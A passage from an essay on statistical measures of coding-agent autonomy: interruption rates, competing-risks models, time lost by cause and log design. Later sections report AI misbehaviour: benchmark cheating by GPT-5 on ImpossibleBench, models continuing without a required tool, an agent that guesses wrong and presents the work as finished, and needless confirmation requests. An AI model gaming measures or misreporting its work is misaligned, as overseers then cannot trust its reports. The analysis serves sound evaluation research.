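The article also doesn't give the number of runs or tasks per session. If staff intervened 0.3 times per run throughout, sessions averaging 18 runs would have 5.4 interventions, and sessions averaging 11 runs would have 3.3. The whole fall could come from people starting new sessions more often, even if the agent needed as much help as before.

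The success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, which makes it less likely that staff had just stopped checking. But Claude judged both the difficulty and success of the sessions, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while Anthropic does not limit the intervention figure to those tasks. A table showing interventions per task and the share of tasks accepted at each level of difficulty would be much easier to interpret.

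Less human involvement can also mean that supervision has become impractical. Among outside customers' agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One of its explanations is that people can't easily approve every step of a long task. Agents on complex tasks may therefore need at least as much help as agents on simple ones but receive less.

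### Disengagements of driverless cars

Engineers who test driverless cars have faced similar counting problems. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode and a human driver takes over. Either the car or the driver can initiate it, much as an agent can stop to ask for clarification or be interrupted by the user. As of 2020, California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report disengagements every year and collisions within ten days.

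*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,000 | 0.08 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.12 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.23 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.59 |

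Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. To allow for this, the researchers model the rate for each car as

λ_i(t) = λ_0(t) × x_i(t)

where x_i(t) is the distance car i drives on day t, and λ_0(t) is the underlying rate per 1,000 miles. A fall in λ_0 means that the cars need fewer takeovers for the same amount of driving. The researchers found that it fell for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI but stayed constant for Zoox.

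Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, re-analysed the same reports using monthly totals. Waymo's totals varied about twice as much as they would have if disengagements had occurred independently at a steadily changing rate. After widening the margins of error to allow for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change, but they still found improvements at Cruise and Pony AI. Interventions in agent logs probably come in bursts too, because one misunderstanding can lead to several corrections, so trends in them need similar caution.

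A few cars or users can also dominate the results. All of Pony AI's early disengagements came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day, which made its starting rate extremely high and its later improvement look dramatic. One developer with a difficult project could skew the results from a small agent log in the same way.

Pan and colleagues warn that counting disengagements misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. A more attentive driver may also intervene earlier and more often in the same car. This fits Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new users, though they also let it act without approval more often. A low intervention rate may therefore reflect a reliable agent or an inattentive user.

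A mile driven by a self-driving car is useful in itself, but a minute of agent work may produce nothing. Measuring agents by disengagements per minute, the equivalent of disengagements per mile for cars, can therefore favour a slow agent.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour of work | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Interventions per completed task | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Agent B needs less help per hour but three times as much per completed task. Pan and colleagues suggest recording agents' exposure in task-hours or tool calls, along with details such as the model version and permission rules. Either measure would help to track one agent over time, but comparing a fast agent with a slow one also requires the number of tasks completed.

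### How long can a person ignore a robot?

Researchers in human-robot interaction approached the problem from the supervisor's side. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time as how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. They combine it with interaction time, which is how long the person must then spend on the robot, to estimate how many robots one person can manage:

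fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

As a rough illustration, we can take the neglect time to be the average working time between interventions, 25 minutes for A and about 33 for B. We ignore the time needed to assign tasks and check results, and assume that no two agents need help at once. If each intervention takes five minutes of a person's attention, one person could manage six copies of A or nearly eight of B. But the six copies of A would complete about 60 tasks an hour, and the eight copies of B only about 20. Fan-out therefore has the same weakness as interventions per hour, unless the analyst also counts what the agents achieve.

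Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) later treated a robot's performance as changing continuously, declining while a person neglects the robot and recovering while they attend to it. The decline and the recovery both depend on the robot's surroundings, so a robot has no single neglect time. A coding agent's neglect time probably also changes when it moves from a small, well-tested project to a large, poorly documented one.

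The working time between interventions only roughly approximates neglect time, because people may leave an agent alone for longer or shorter than they should. An agent that goes wrong in the first step of a five-hour job, as in the Rakuten story, might run for all five hours, but its neglect time would be a few minutes. A developer could estimate neglect time by saving a copy of the agent's work every ten minutes and asking reviewers when it first went wrong.

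## Comparing models, users and settings

According to Anthropic, users with around ten Claude Code sessions interrupt 5% of runs, and more experienced users interrupt about 9%. Use of full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without permission prompts, also increases with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic's researchers attribute both figures to a change of strategy. In their view, new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups differ in more than experience, and the share of runs that people interrupt also depends on how long the runs last.

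### Longer runs or quicker interruptions

The table shows two ways for the share to rise from 5% to 9%. The hazards are invented and constant.

| | New users | Experienced users, if their runs last longer | Experienced users, if they interrupt sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per minute | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.094 |
| All other endings per minute | 0.95 | 0.506 | 0.95 |
| Mean run | 1.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
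| Share of runs interrupted | 5% | 9% | 9% |

In the middle column, experienced users are no quicker to interrupt than new users, but their runs take longer to end in other ways, which leaves more time for an interruption. This is only an illustration, and Anthropic's article doesn't report run lengths by experience. Anthropic could find out which column is closer to the truth by comparing interruptions per minute of running time at each level of experience, leaving out waits for permission.

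Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions suggests that longer runs could explain much of the rise in interruptions. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions by Claude, and an expert's to about 12. If users had a constant 1% chance of interrupting at each action, novices would interrupt 5% of runs and experts 11%, a bigger rise than Anthropic found. But "expert" in that study means someone who knows the subject of the task well, not necessarily someone who has used Claude Code many times.

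Permission prompts complicate the comparison further. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, but someone using full auto-approval has to interrupt the agent. Unless the log records refusals as interruptions, new users will seem to object less often than they do.

### Two regression models

Analysts usually want to compare several factors at once, such as the model, the user's experience and the permission settings, and they can do this with a regression. Two kinds of regression are common when runs can end in different ways.

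The cause-specific Cox model describes the hazard of one stopping cause, k:

h_k(t | x) = h_k0(t) × e^(βx)

Here x might be 1 for runs with full auto-approval and 0 for the rest. The baseline hazard h_k0(t) can take any shape, and e^β is the hazard ratio. If the ratio for interruptions is 2, then among runs still going at any given minute, users are twice as likely to interrupt one with full auto-approval as one without it.

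To estimate β, the analyst compares each interrupted run with all the runs that were still going at the same age. Suppose three runs have reached minute 4, two of them with auto-approval, and a user interrupts one. If the hazard ratio is 2, each auto-approved run had a 2/(2 + 2 + 1) = 40% chance of being the one interrupted, and the other run had a 20% chance. The analyst chooses the β that makes the interruptions in the log most likely overall. Runs that end in any other way are included in the comparisons only until they end.

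The Fine–Gray model has a similar formula:

λ_k(t | x) = λ_k0(t) × e^(γx)

The difference lies in which runs count as at risk. For interruptions, the Fine–Gray model includes every run that nobody has interrupted yet, even if the agent completed it an hour ago. This seems strange, since nobody can interrupt a finished run, but it links the rate λ_k, called the subdistribution hazard, directly to the cumulative incidence:

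F_k(t) = 1 − e^(−∫λ_k(u) du), from u = 0 to u = t

| | Cause-specific Cox model | Fine–Gray model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at risk of interruption | those still going | those still going and those that ended in another way |
| Question it answers | Are users quicker to interrupt a run that is still going? | Have users interrupted a larger share of all runs by a given time? |

Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, show how the two hazards are related:

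λ_k(t) = h_k(t) × S(t) / (1 − F_k(t))

The fraction S(t)/(1 − F_k(t)) is the share of the Fine–Gray risk group that is still running. It starts at 1 and falls as runs end in other ways. After ten minutes, it has fallen to 9% for agent A from the earlier examples, but only to 45% for agent B. B's interruption hazard is always 1.5 times A's, but the ratio of their subdistribution hazards grows from 1.5 at the start to 7.7 at minute 10.

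Both models assume a constant ratio, and Putter and colleagues point out that this assumption usually can't hold for both at once. If an analyst fits a Fine–Gray model to A and B anyway, the estimated ratio is a kind of average over time that may not describe any particular minute well.

### When the two models disagree

Suppose a new model takes on longer work than the old one. The hazard of interruption falls from 0.05 to 0.04 per minute, and the hazard of all other endings falls from 0.95 to 0.36. Cox regression gives a hazard ratio of 0.8, so users are less likely to interrupt in any given minute. But the share of runs they eventually interrupt doubles from 5% to 10%, and the Fine–Gray ratio is about 2.

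*Understanding competing risks* explains this kind of result by treating each run as ending in two steps. The overall hazard determines when the run ends, and the relative sizes of the separate hazards at that moment determine how it ends. With the new model, runs end later, and interruptions make up a larger share of the overall hazard. Neither regression is wrong, because they measure different things.

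The hazard ratio and the subdistribution hazard ratio can differ widely in real data. *Multiple time scales in modeling the incidence of infections* compares the most and least severely ill patients in intensive care. For infection with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, the hazard ratio was 1.52 and the subdistribution hazard ratio was 5.79. A likely reason is that the sickest patients stayed in intensive care longer.

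Neither basic model accounts for similarities between runs by the same user. *Systematic comparison of approaches to analyze clustered competing risks data* notes this limitation for the Fine–Gray model. Resampling whole users, as with percentiles, is a simple way to get more realistic margins of error.

### Users choose their settings and tasks

A regression can describe a difference between two groups without showing what caused it. Suppose users interrupt 4% of easy runs and 12% of hard ones, whatever the permission settings. If 80% of runs with auto-approval are easy, but only 30% of runs without it are, users will interrupt 5.6% of runs with auto-approval and 9.6% of runs without it. Auto-approval then seems to prevent interruptions, although it has no effect on them.

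In Anthropic's expertise study, experts' prompts led to 2.4 times as many actions as novices' prompts. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up their five-point expertise scale added only 9%. Four steps add about 40%, so much of the original gap probably came from the other factors.

The comparison by number of sessions has further problems. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later. Someone had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time. These people were probably unusual from the start, and their latest sessions often used newer models than their first.

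Users who stay also differ from those who leave. Suppose half of new users interrupt 1% of their runs and the other half 9%, for an average of 5%. If all the users who rarely interrupt give up on the product, the average rises to 9%, even though nobody's behavior has changed. It isn't known whether this happened, but novices do seem more likely to give up. In the expertise study, they abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would remove this bias, though not the effect of newer models.

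### Labels that depend on what happens during a run

Grouping runs by whether something happens partway through makes the runs where it happens look longer. Suppose agent A starts a subagent at a rate of 0.10 per minute, and this has no effect on when the run stops. The overall stopping hazard is constant at 0.25 per minute, so the mean run is 4 minutes. Runs with a subagent last 6.9 minutes on average and runs without one last 2.9 minutes, because a longer run has more time to start a subagent.

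The solution is to let a run's label change when the agent starts its first subagent. In 1,000 such runs, the agent works for a total of about 2,857 minutes before starting any subagent, and 714 runs end during that time. It works for another 1,143 minutes afterwards, and the other 286 runs end then. The hazard is 0.25 per minute in both periods, so the false difference disappears. The Cox model can handle labels that change during a run.

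The Fine–Gray model handles time-dependent covariates badly. Poguntke, Schumacher and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation shows undesirable results for competing risks analysis with time-dependent covariates*, studied pneumonia that patients catch in hospital. In simulations where pneumonia had no effect on death or discharge, an extended Fine–Gray model still showed an effect. The model counts people who have gone home as still at risk of dying in hospital and keeps the pneumonia status they had when they left, so the group without pneumonia fills up with people who can no longer die there.

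The same would happen with A's subagents. At minute 10, the subdistribution hazard of interruption would be more than four times as high for runs with a subagent as for runs without one, although the true hazards are equal. Poguntke and colleagues recommend the cause-specific analysis when labels change and some observations are censored.

### Effects with and without the other endings

*Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses* recommends the cause-specific Cox model for questions about causes, such as whether an exposure contributes to a disease. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) disagree in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*. They argue that a hazard ratio generally has no causal interpretation, even in a randomised trial, because it compares only those still at risk, and the treatment may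 have affected who remains in that group.

For example, a developer might randomly give half of users a display that makes it easier to spot a stuck agent in the first five minutes but has no effect later. In each group, 20 of 100 runs are stuck. By minute 5, users with the display have stopped 15 of the stuck runs and users without it have stopped 5, and no other runs have ended. From then on, everyone interrupts stuck runs at 0.20 per minute and other runs at 0.01. The interruption hazard just after minute 5 is

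- with the display: (5 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.01) / 85 = 0.021
- without it: (15 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.01) / 95 = 0.040

The display seems to halve the hazard at a time when it has no effect. Hazards are still useful for describing how runs end, but Young and colleagues advise measuring a treatment's effect by comparing the probability that an event has happened by a given time.

They distinguish two such effects. The total effect is the whole change in the probability, including any change that occurs because the treatment makes other events more or less common. The direct effect is the change that would occur if those other events were prevented. Their example is a trial of high-dose oestrogen in 252 men with prostate cancer. The ranges below come from different ways of estimating the same effects over five years.

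| | Risk ratio, oestrogen against placebo | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer, total effect | 0.76 to 0.78 | 6 to 7 points lower |
| Death from other causes, total effect | 1.19 to 1.28 | 8 to 12 points higher |
| Death from prostate cancer, direct effect | 0.91 to 0.98 | 1 to 3 points lower |

Oestrogen seemed to protect against death from prostate cancer, but perhaps mainly because more of the men who took it died of something else first. The trial was too small for us to be sure, and all the margins of error include the possibility of no effect.

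Agents can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example where agent A asks more questions, users interrupt 6% of its runs instead of 8%, only because more runs end with a question before the user interrupts. That fall is the total effect. If clarification stops are independent of the other endings, users would interrupt 8.7% of runs with either version if there were no clarification stops, so the direct effect is zero. Reporting only the fall in interruptions would hide the rise in clarification stops from 8% to 30% of runs.

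In a randomised trial that follows every run to its end, simply comparing the two groups gives the total effect. Estimating the direct effect requires stronger assumptions. The log must record everything that influences both the other endings and the event under study, and there must be a realistic way to prevent the other endings. Young and colleagues point out that nobody can eliminate death and no hospital would refuse to discharge patients who have recovered.

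Some endings of a run are easier to prevent, but the method can matter. A developer could switch off agent A's question tool, which would force it to guess, or send an automatic reply telling it to use its own judgement. The agent might behave differently in each case, so there would be two direct effects instead of one.

### Designing a fair comparison

A company could solve the problem of users choosing their own settings by randomly assigning which new users start with auto-approval switched on. Some would switch it off, so the analyst should compare everyone according to the setting they were given. Comparing only those who kept it would again make the groups depend on users' own choices.

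Large differences can be detected with a modest number of runs. A trial needs about 630 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9%. If each user contributes 30 runs, and runs by the same user are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the trial needs about 1,550 runs from 52 users in each group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take over 8,000 runs in each group, even if all the runs were independent.

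Assigning the setting separately for each run would require fewer users, but it could confuse them and wouldn't show how their habits develop. This method works better for comparing two models that look the same to the user.

When random assignment is impossible, analysts can compare similar tasks, as Anthropic did when it studied expertise. They should match on what was known before the run started, such as the request and the size of the project. Matching on the number of files the agent changed would be a mistake, because the setting may have affected that number. Matching also leaves out things the log doesn't contain, such as how urgently the user needs the result.

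The strongest comparisons give different agents the same tasks under the same stopping rules, with the same time limit, permissions and prepared answers to likely questions. Otherwise, one agent may run longer only because its product asks for permission less often. Once these conditions match, developers can change one stopping rule at a time to see how it affects the results.

### How many failures before asking for help?

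Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, did this with a rule for when an agent asks for help. Their agent played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. The agent divided each task into smaller ones and counted a failure whenever one of these took too many steps. It tried to correct itself after each failure, and asked a person for help only when the number of failures in a row exceeded a threshold, so with a threshold of three, it asked after the fourth.

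The researchers varied the threshold on two tasks. The agent succeeded every time at making a wooden sword with the threshold set at five or lower. Making a stone pickaxe takes more steps, and success fell sharply at thresholds above three. Raising the threshold from one to three on this task cut the person's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, the agent worked longer without help, but this mostly gave it more time to get stuck and made the total time much less predictable.

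Wang and colleagues therefore used a threshold of three in their main experiment, in which ten people with Minecraft experience each helped with 15 tasks. How the agent asked for help also made a large difference on the hard tasks.

| Hard tasks | Success rate | Human time per task | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10% | none | none |
| Person reads the agent's log and gives advice | 68% | 310 seconds | 20.5% |
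| Agent asks questions and turns the answers into a plan | 82% | 79 seconds | 6.3% |

The agent that asked questions needed about a quarter as much human time as the one that only showed its log, and it succeeded more often. Both used the same threshold, so counting only clarification stops could miss much of the difference in how much help they needed.

Some of the human time saved at high thresholds may come from agents that run out of time before they reach the threshold. These agents never ask for help, so they use no human time, but they also fail. The time figures may also leave out failed attempts, since the researchers measure total time up to completion and give no figure for the unaided agent on hard tasks.

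The best threshold will probably differ for other agents and tasks. A coding agent can often test its own work, so it might be worth allowing it more failures, but a failed attempt can also damage files, unlike a failed search for stone. A developer could find a suitable threshold by randomly assigning several values to similar tasks and recording accepted completions, failures and minutes of human help for each value, including help given on failed attempts.

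## Measures to report in place of run length

Length of stay is a common sign of a hospital's quality and costs, but a short stay can mean that the patient recovered quickly or died. Medical researchers have therefore long faced the problem that run length poses for agents. *Competing risks modeling of length of hospital stay enhances risk-stratification*, a study of 15,463 children in Malawi, distinguishes stays that ended in discharge, death, referral or leaving without permission. The cumulative incidence of discharge was 40% lower among HIV-positive children, which could reflect slower recoveries, more deaths or both.

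### Short stays, good and bad

*How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* (Brock, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) compared four ways of treating deaths. In their invented example, ten patients enter hospital with pneumonia. Five become stable within a week, two die, and three are still unstable on day 7, when the records end.

| How the analyst treats the two deaths | Estimated share stable by day 7 |
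|---|---|
| Leaves those patients out | 62.5% |
| Censors them on the day they died | 57% |
| Gives them the longest possible stay | 50% |
| Counts death as a competing risk | 50% |

Five of the ten patients became stable, so the correct figure is 50%. Assigning the longest stay to the patients who died also gives 50%, but it loses the times of death.

Leaving out the deaths can also make a harmful treatment look good, because deaths remove patients who would have had long stays, so the survivors seem to leave sooner. Brock and colleagues simulated trials with 750 patients in each group, in which one group had a 15% higher hazard of discharge. When that group also had a 50% higher hazard of death, the analysis without deaths found a difference in discharge in 95% of trials, and the competing-risks analysis found one in 26%. When its hazard of death was a third lower instead, the analysis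 without deaths found a difference in 14% of trials, and the competing-risks analysis found one in 77%.

The same happens when an analyst times only completed runs. If agent A's failure hazard rises from 0.01 to 0.26 per minute and nothing else changes, its completed runs average two minutes instead of four. The agent appears twice as fast, but it completes only 40% of its runs instead of 80%.

### What a single score hides

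Researchers in intensive care tried to solve the problem with ventilator-free days, a score that combines survival with time on a breathing machine. A patient who comes off the ventilator on day 10 and survives scores 28 − 10 = 18. A patient who dies, or is still on the ventilator after 28 days, scores zero. *Challenges and limitations of using ventilator-free days as an outcome* (Bruhn, Kattan and Cavalcanti, 2024) lists giving both outcomes the same score as one of the main criticisms, because patients, relatives and doctors value them very differently.

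Very different results can also produce the same score. According to *Ventilator-Free Day Outcomes Can Be Misleading*, a median of ten ventilator-free days could mean either that 10% of patients died and the survivors typically spent 14 days on a ventilator, or that 40% died and the survivors typically spent five.

In *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation*, Serpa, Bailey and colleagues (2024) simulated a treatment that cut deaths from 20% to 15% but lengthened ventilation among survivors from 5 days to 6.5. With 300 patients in each group, two standard competing-risks tests detected a difference in only 5% of simulated trials, the rate expected if the treatment had no effect. These tests compare the cumulative incidence of coming off the ventilator alive, so reporting that measure without deaths can also hide opposing effects. Bruhn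 and colleagues cite a real example, a steroid trial whose results suggested shorter ventilation but more deaths.

Differing definitions add further confusion. *Relevant Outcomes in Pediatric Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Studies* describes a patient who comes off the ventilator on day 10 and dies on day 20, scoring ten under one definition and zero under another. *Reporting of Hospital-Free Days As an Outcome Measure in Critical Care Trials* (Shackleton, Vollam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 trials that used a similar score. More than half did not specify how they counted deaths, and 69 did not report all three of the score's components (deaths, length of stay and readmissions).

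An equivalent score for agents might be ten minus the minutes to completion, or zero if the run isn't completed within ten minutes. An agent that completes every run in 4.9 minutes would average 5.1. So would one that completes 60% of its runs in 1.5 minutes each and fails the rest, since 0.60 × 8.5 = 5.1. Bruhn and colleagues advise doctors to look at both the score and its components, and the same advice applies to measuring agents. Five measures, reported together, cover most of what run length leaves out.

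### Accepted completions by time and task size

Someone about to give an agent a task mainly wants to know how likely it is to return work worth keeping, and how soon. The cumulative incidence of accepted completion answers this:

F_accepted(t) = the sum, over every ending time up to t, of S just before that time × (accepted completions / runs at risk)

The analyst calculates this measure separately for small, medium and large tasks, and treats completions that the user rejects as a separate kind of ending. A run's completion time is when the agent finished, even if the user checked the work later. The calculation requires each run's length and ending, a judgement on whether the user kept the work, and an estimate of the task's size. Size estimates are rough, so the data probably support only a few broad bands, such as under 15 minutes of human work, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour.

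The last run in a session has no later message to show whether the user accepted the work. Sessions in TraceLab average 9.2 runs, so this affects about one run in nine. If users clearly accepted 60% of runs and another 11% were completed with no later message, the acceptance rate is between 60% and 71%.

The main weakness of this measure is that users accept bad work. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code that users had accepted. Commits introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where agents wrote almost all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it.

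### Hazards and interventions

Cause-specific hazards show how quickly each kind of ending arrives while the agent is working:

h_k = runs that ended from cause k / total active minutes

Analysts should again calculate the hazards separately for each stretch of a run. This requires the same records as the cumulative incidence, plus active time. The hazards can show whether users have become quicker to interrupt or the agent quicker to ask. But a low hazard can simply mean that the agent is slow, as with B's low rate of interventions per hour.

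Interventions per accepted task correct for this by dividing by results instead of minutes:

interventions per accepted task = all interventions / accepted tasks

The ratio of human interventions to useful results measures how much help each result required, but it also falls when people stop checking. The numerator includes interventions on tasks that later failed, because that help took people just as much time. The log must therefore link runs that belong to the same task.

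### Restricted mean time and time lost by cause

The restricted mean run time is the average run length when no run counts for more than τ minutes:

μ(τ) = ∫ S(u) du, from u = 0 to u = τ

If each run's length is capped at τ = 10 minutes, a four-minute run counts as four minutes and a three-hour run counts as ten, so a few very long runs can't dominate the average. To compute this capped average, the analyst needs only the survival curve up to minute ten and can keep unfinished runs in the data as censored. The result shows how much of the first ten minutes an average run lasts.

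The rest of the ten minutes falls after the run has ended, and an analyst can divide it by stopping cause:

L_k(τ) = ∫ F_k(u) du, from u = 0 to u = τ

With τ set to 10 minutes, a run that completes at minute 4 adds six minutes to completion, and one that a user interrupts at minute 7 adds three to interruption. The restricted mean and the average times for all the causes add up to τ. Andersen, Canudas-Romo and Keiding introduced this division for causes of death in *Cause-specific measures of life years lost*, and it doesn't require the causes to be independent. Statisticians call each part "time lost", but the term is misleading for completions because the user gains the remaining minutes when an agent finishes early.

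*Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* expresses ventilator-free days as 28 minus the number of days until a patient comes off the ventilator alive, with that number capped at 28. The average score is therefore the average time "lost" to coming off the ventilator alive. A full breakdown by cause would also include the time lost to death.

*The use of restricted mean time lost under competing risks data* (Lyu, Hou and Chen, 2020) proposes time lost as an alternative to the subdistribution hazard ratio from regression, which is hard to interpret and is assumed to stay constant over time. A result such as "out of ten minutes, users waited two minutes less for finished work" does not require that assumption.

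The cutoff affects how large a difference looks. Serpa and colleagues point out that cutting ventilation from three days to two is a 33% improvement, but the same change raises ventilator-free days from 25 to 26, or about 4%. An agent that completes every run in two minutes instead of three raises its time after completion from 7 to 8 minutes with a ten-minute cutoff, and from 57 to 58 minutes with a one-hour cutoff. Mozumder, Rutherford and Lambert advise choosing the cutoff in advance and for a practical reason (*Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost*, 2021). For an agent, the cutoff might be how long users are willing to wait.

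### Runs without a natural ending

The last measure shows how much of the record is missing:

unresolved share = (limit stops + runs still open) / all runs

One measure to report is the share of runs cut off by a limit or by the end of the data. Calculating it requires a record of the limits in force and of every run that started, including unfinished ones, because dropping those can make the share look lower than it is. When the share is high, the other figures depend heavily on the cutoff. A low share doesn't prove that the agent works well, since an agent that gives up after a minute never reaches a limit.

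### The five measures for agents A and B

The table treats every completion as accepted, which overstates both agents' performance. It has no breakdown by task size because both agents work on the same tasks. The figure for interventions per accepted task assumes that work resumes unchanged after each intervention.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted completion within ten minutes | 73% | 32% |
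| Hazard of accepted completion, per active minute | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Hazard of interruption or clarification stop | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hazard of failure | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Interventions per accepted task | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Restricted mean run time, up to ten minutes | 3.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Time lost to accepted completion | 5.1 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Time lost to interruption or clarification stop | 1.0 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
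| Time lost to failure | 0.3 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| Runs still open at ten minutes | 8% | 37% |

B has the longer restricted mean run time, but reporting only that figure would repeat the error of ranking agents by mean duration. The time lost by cause shows why the figure is misleading. Over the first ten minutes, A's users have the finished work available for an average of 5.1 minutes, compared with 1.8 minutes for B's users.

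The two agents look almost the same in the row for interruptions and clarification stops, because much of the help B needs comes after minute ten. The number of interventions per accepted task includes that later help.

All these figures describe runs that users were free to interrupt. Estimating what would have happened without interruptions still requires bounds or further assumptions.

### What a log needs to contain

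An analyst can calculate all five measures from one row per run.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Start | when the agent began acting on a person's message, and which task the run belongs to |
| Stop | when the last model call, tool or subagent finished |
| Stopping cause | one of the five causes, or "still open" |
| Who or what caused it | the user, the agent, the harness, the model service or another program |
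| Active time | minutes of work without waits for a person, and the number of steps |
| Limit | any cap on time, steps or spending, and whether the agent knew about it |
| Settings | the model version, permission rules and available tools |
| Task size | how long a person would need, estimated from the request alone |
| Later correction | whether the user rejected, repaired or discarded the work |

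The fourth field matters because the same cause of stopping can have different origins. A dropped connection and an agent that breaks its own test environment are both failures, but only the second reflects on the agent.

Bouke proposes a more detailed record for safety tests, with a row for every attempt the agent makes. One field, which records whether the agent tried to stop and whether the harness allowed it to, would also be useful for ordinary runs. In one incident Bouke describes, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task with a command that didn't work because of a configuration error, then tried to give up seven more times. Without this field, a log would show only a long, persistent run.

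Neither TraceLab nor SWE-chat, the two large public collections of real coding sessions, covers everything on the list. TraceLab has timestamps for every event and pseudonyms that link sessions by the same user. But Zhu and colleagues removed the text of all messages and tool calls to protect privacy, so the released data doesn't show whether a closing message was a question or whether the user accepted the work. Researchers could avoid this in future datasets by labeling both before deleting the text.

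SWE-chat comes closer because it keeps the conversations. An analyst can use them to work out most stopping causes and later corrections, and to estimate task size from the requests. But the fields that Baumann and colleagues describe do not include preset limits, and abandoned sessions are missing. Commits provide a second check on acceptance, but the researchers could match code to sessions unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases. Where a match exists, deletion is a fairly reliable sign of rejection. In 92 of 100 manually checked deletions of agent-written code, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

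The companies that make coding agents are in a better position to report these measures. Claude Code and Codex already log the model, the permission mode and the time of every event by default, according to Zhu and colleagues. Recording task size, acceptance and a reliable label for why each run stopped would take new work.

### How targets would distort the measures

Any of these measures could become less informative once a company rewards its staff for improving it or trains its models to do so. Hospital-free days show how this might happen. Of the 110 trials that Shackleton and colleagues reviewed, 34 counted time in a nursing home, hospice or rehabilitation centre as time out of hospital. A hospital judged by that definition could raise its score by moving patients to a nursing home, even if they were no better. Another 18 trials stopped counting at the first discharge, so a patient's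 return the next day would not lower the score.

The number of interventions is probably the easiest target to exploit for agents. Suppose a developer trains agent A never to ask questions. Wherever it would have asked, it now guesses wrong and presents the work as finished. Suppose also that users don't notice these mistakes and all its other completed work is correct.

| | A asks when unsure | A guesses |
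|---|---|---|
| Interventions per accepted task | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Tasks that users accept | 95% | 96% |
| Tasks done correctly | 95% | 87% |

Both figures in the company's logs improve, but the share of correct work falls by eight percentage points. Only an independent check of accepted work would reveal the drop.

A product can also reduce interventions by making the agent harder to stop. If a less visible stop button halves B's interruption hazard, B's interventions per accepted task fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and its average run lengthens from 10 minutes to almost 12. If the interruptions were not helping, B still completes 71% of its tasks. If they were preventing damage, the new button makes outcomes worse even though interventions per accepted task have fallen.

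Splitting work into easy pieces has a similar effect. A job that needs three interventions has a rate of 3.0 interventions per task if it counts as one task, but 0.5 if the company splits it into six. Grouping the pieces by the user's original goal prevents this. Dividing interventions by the estimated hours of human work also helps, if someone outside the product team makes the estimates.

Publishing all five measures together makes them harder to distort, because most tricks that improve one worsen another. The guessing agent is an exception, so a company also needs reviewers to check a random sample of accepted work. It should keep the results out of training, or the model may learn to satisfy the reviewers.

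### Is a good question a sign of competence?

Under the definition that Feng and colleagues use, an agent that consults its user is less autonomous than one that doesn't. The opposing view is that knowing when to ask is a skill, and that a measure which penalises agents for asking will reward recklessness.

There is decent evidence that agents do worse when they can't or won't hand a problem back. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person cut its cheating rate on one group of tasks from 54% to 9%, although the extra option may have changed its behaviour in other ways. In another benchmark, FeasiGen, researchers removed a tool that the task required. Nine models carried on anyway, at rates from 23.5% to 73.9%. Such runs could be long and free of interventions without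 being desirable.

More human involvement doesn't necessarily slow the work down. In SWE-chat, sessions in which people and agents both wrote code took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 10.7 minutes when the agent wrote almost all of it. The tasks may have differed between the two groups, and the figures leave out time people spent coding before or after the session.

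But some questions are a nuisance, like the unwanted requests for confirmation that Tang and colleagues found. An agent may also ask for something it could have learned by reading the next file. Counting every question as a sign of competence would reward these needless questions.

The two views conflict less if analysts measure autonomy and quality separately. A question uses a person's time, so it should count as an intervention but not as a failure. Whether it was a good question depends on how much time it took and what it achieved. In the example above, asking leads to about ten more interventions per 100 tasks than guessing and about eight more correct results. That is worthwhile if an answer takes a minute and a mistake takes an hour to repair. Feng and colleagues' proposed test, which compares how much help agents need to reach the same success rate, also gives the guessing agent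 no advantage unless its work is equally good.

### Stakes and permissions

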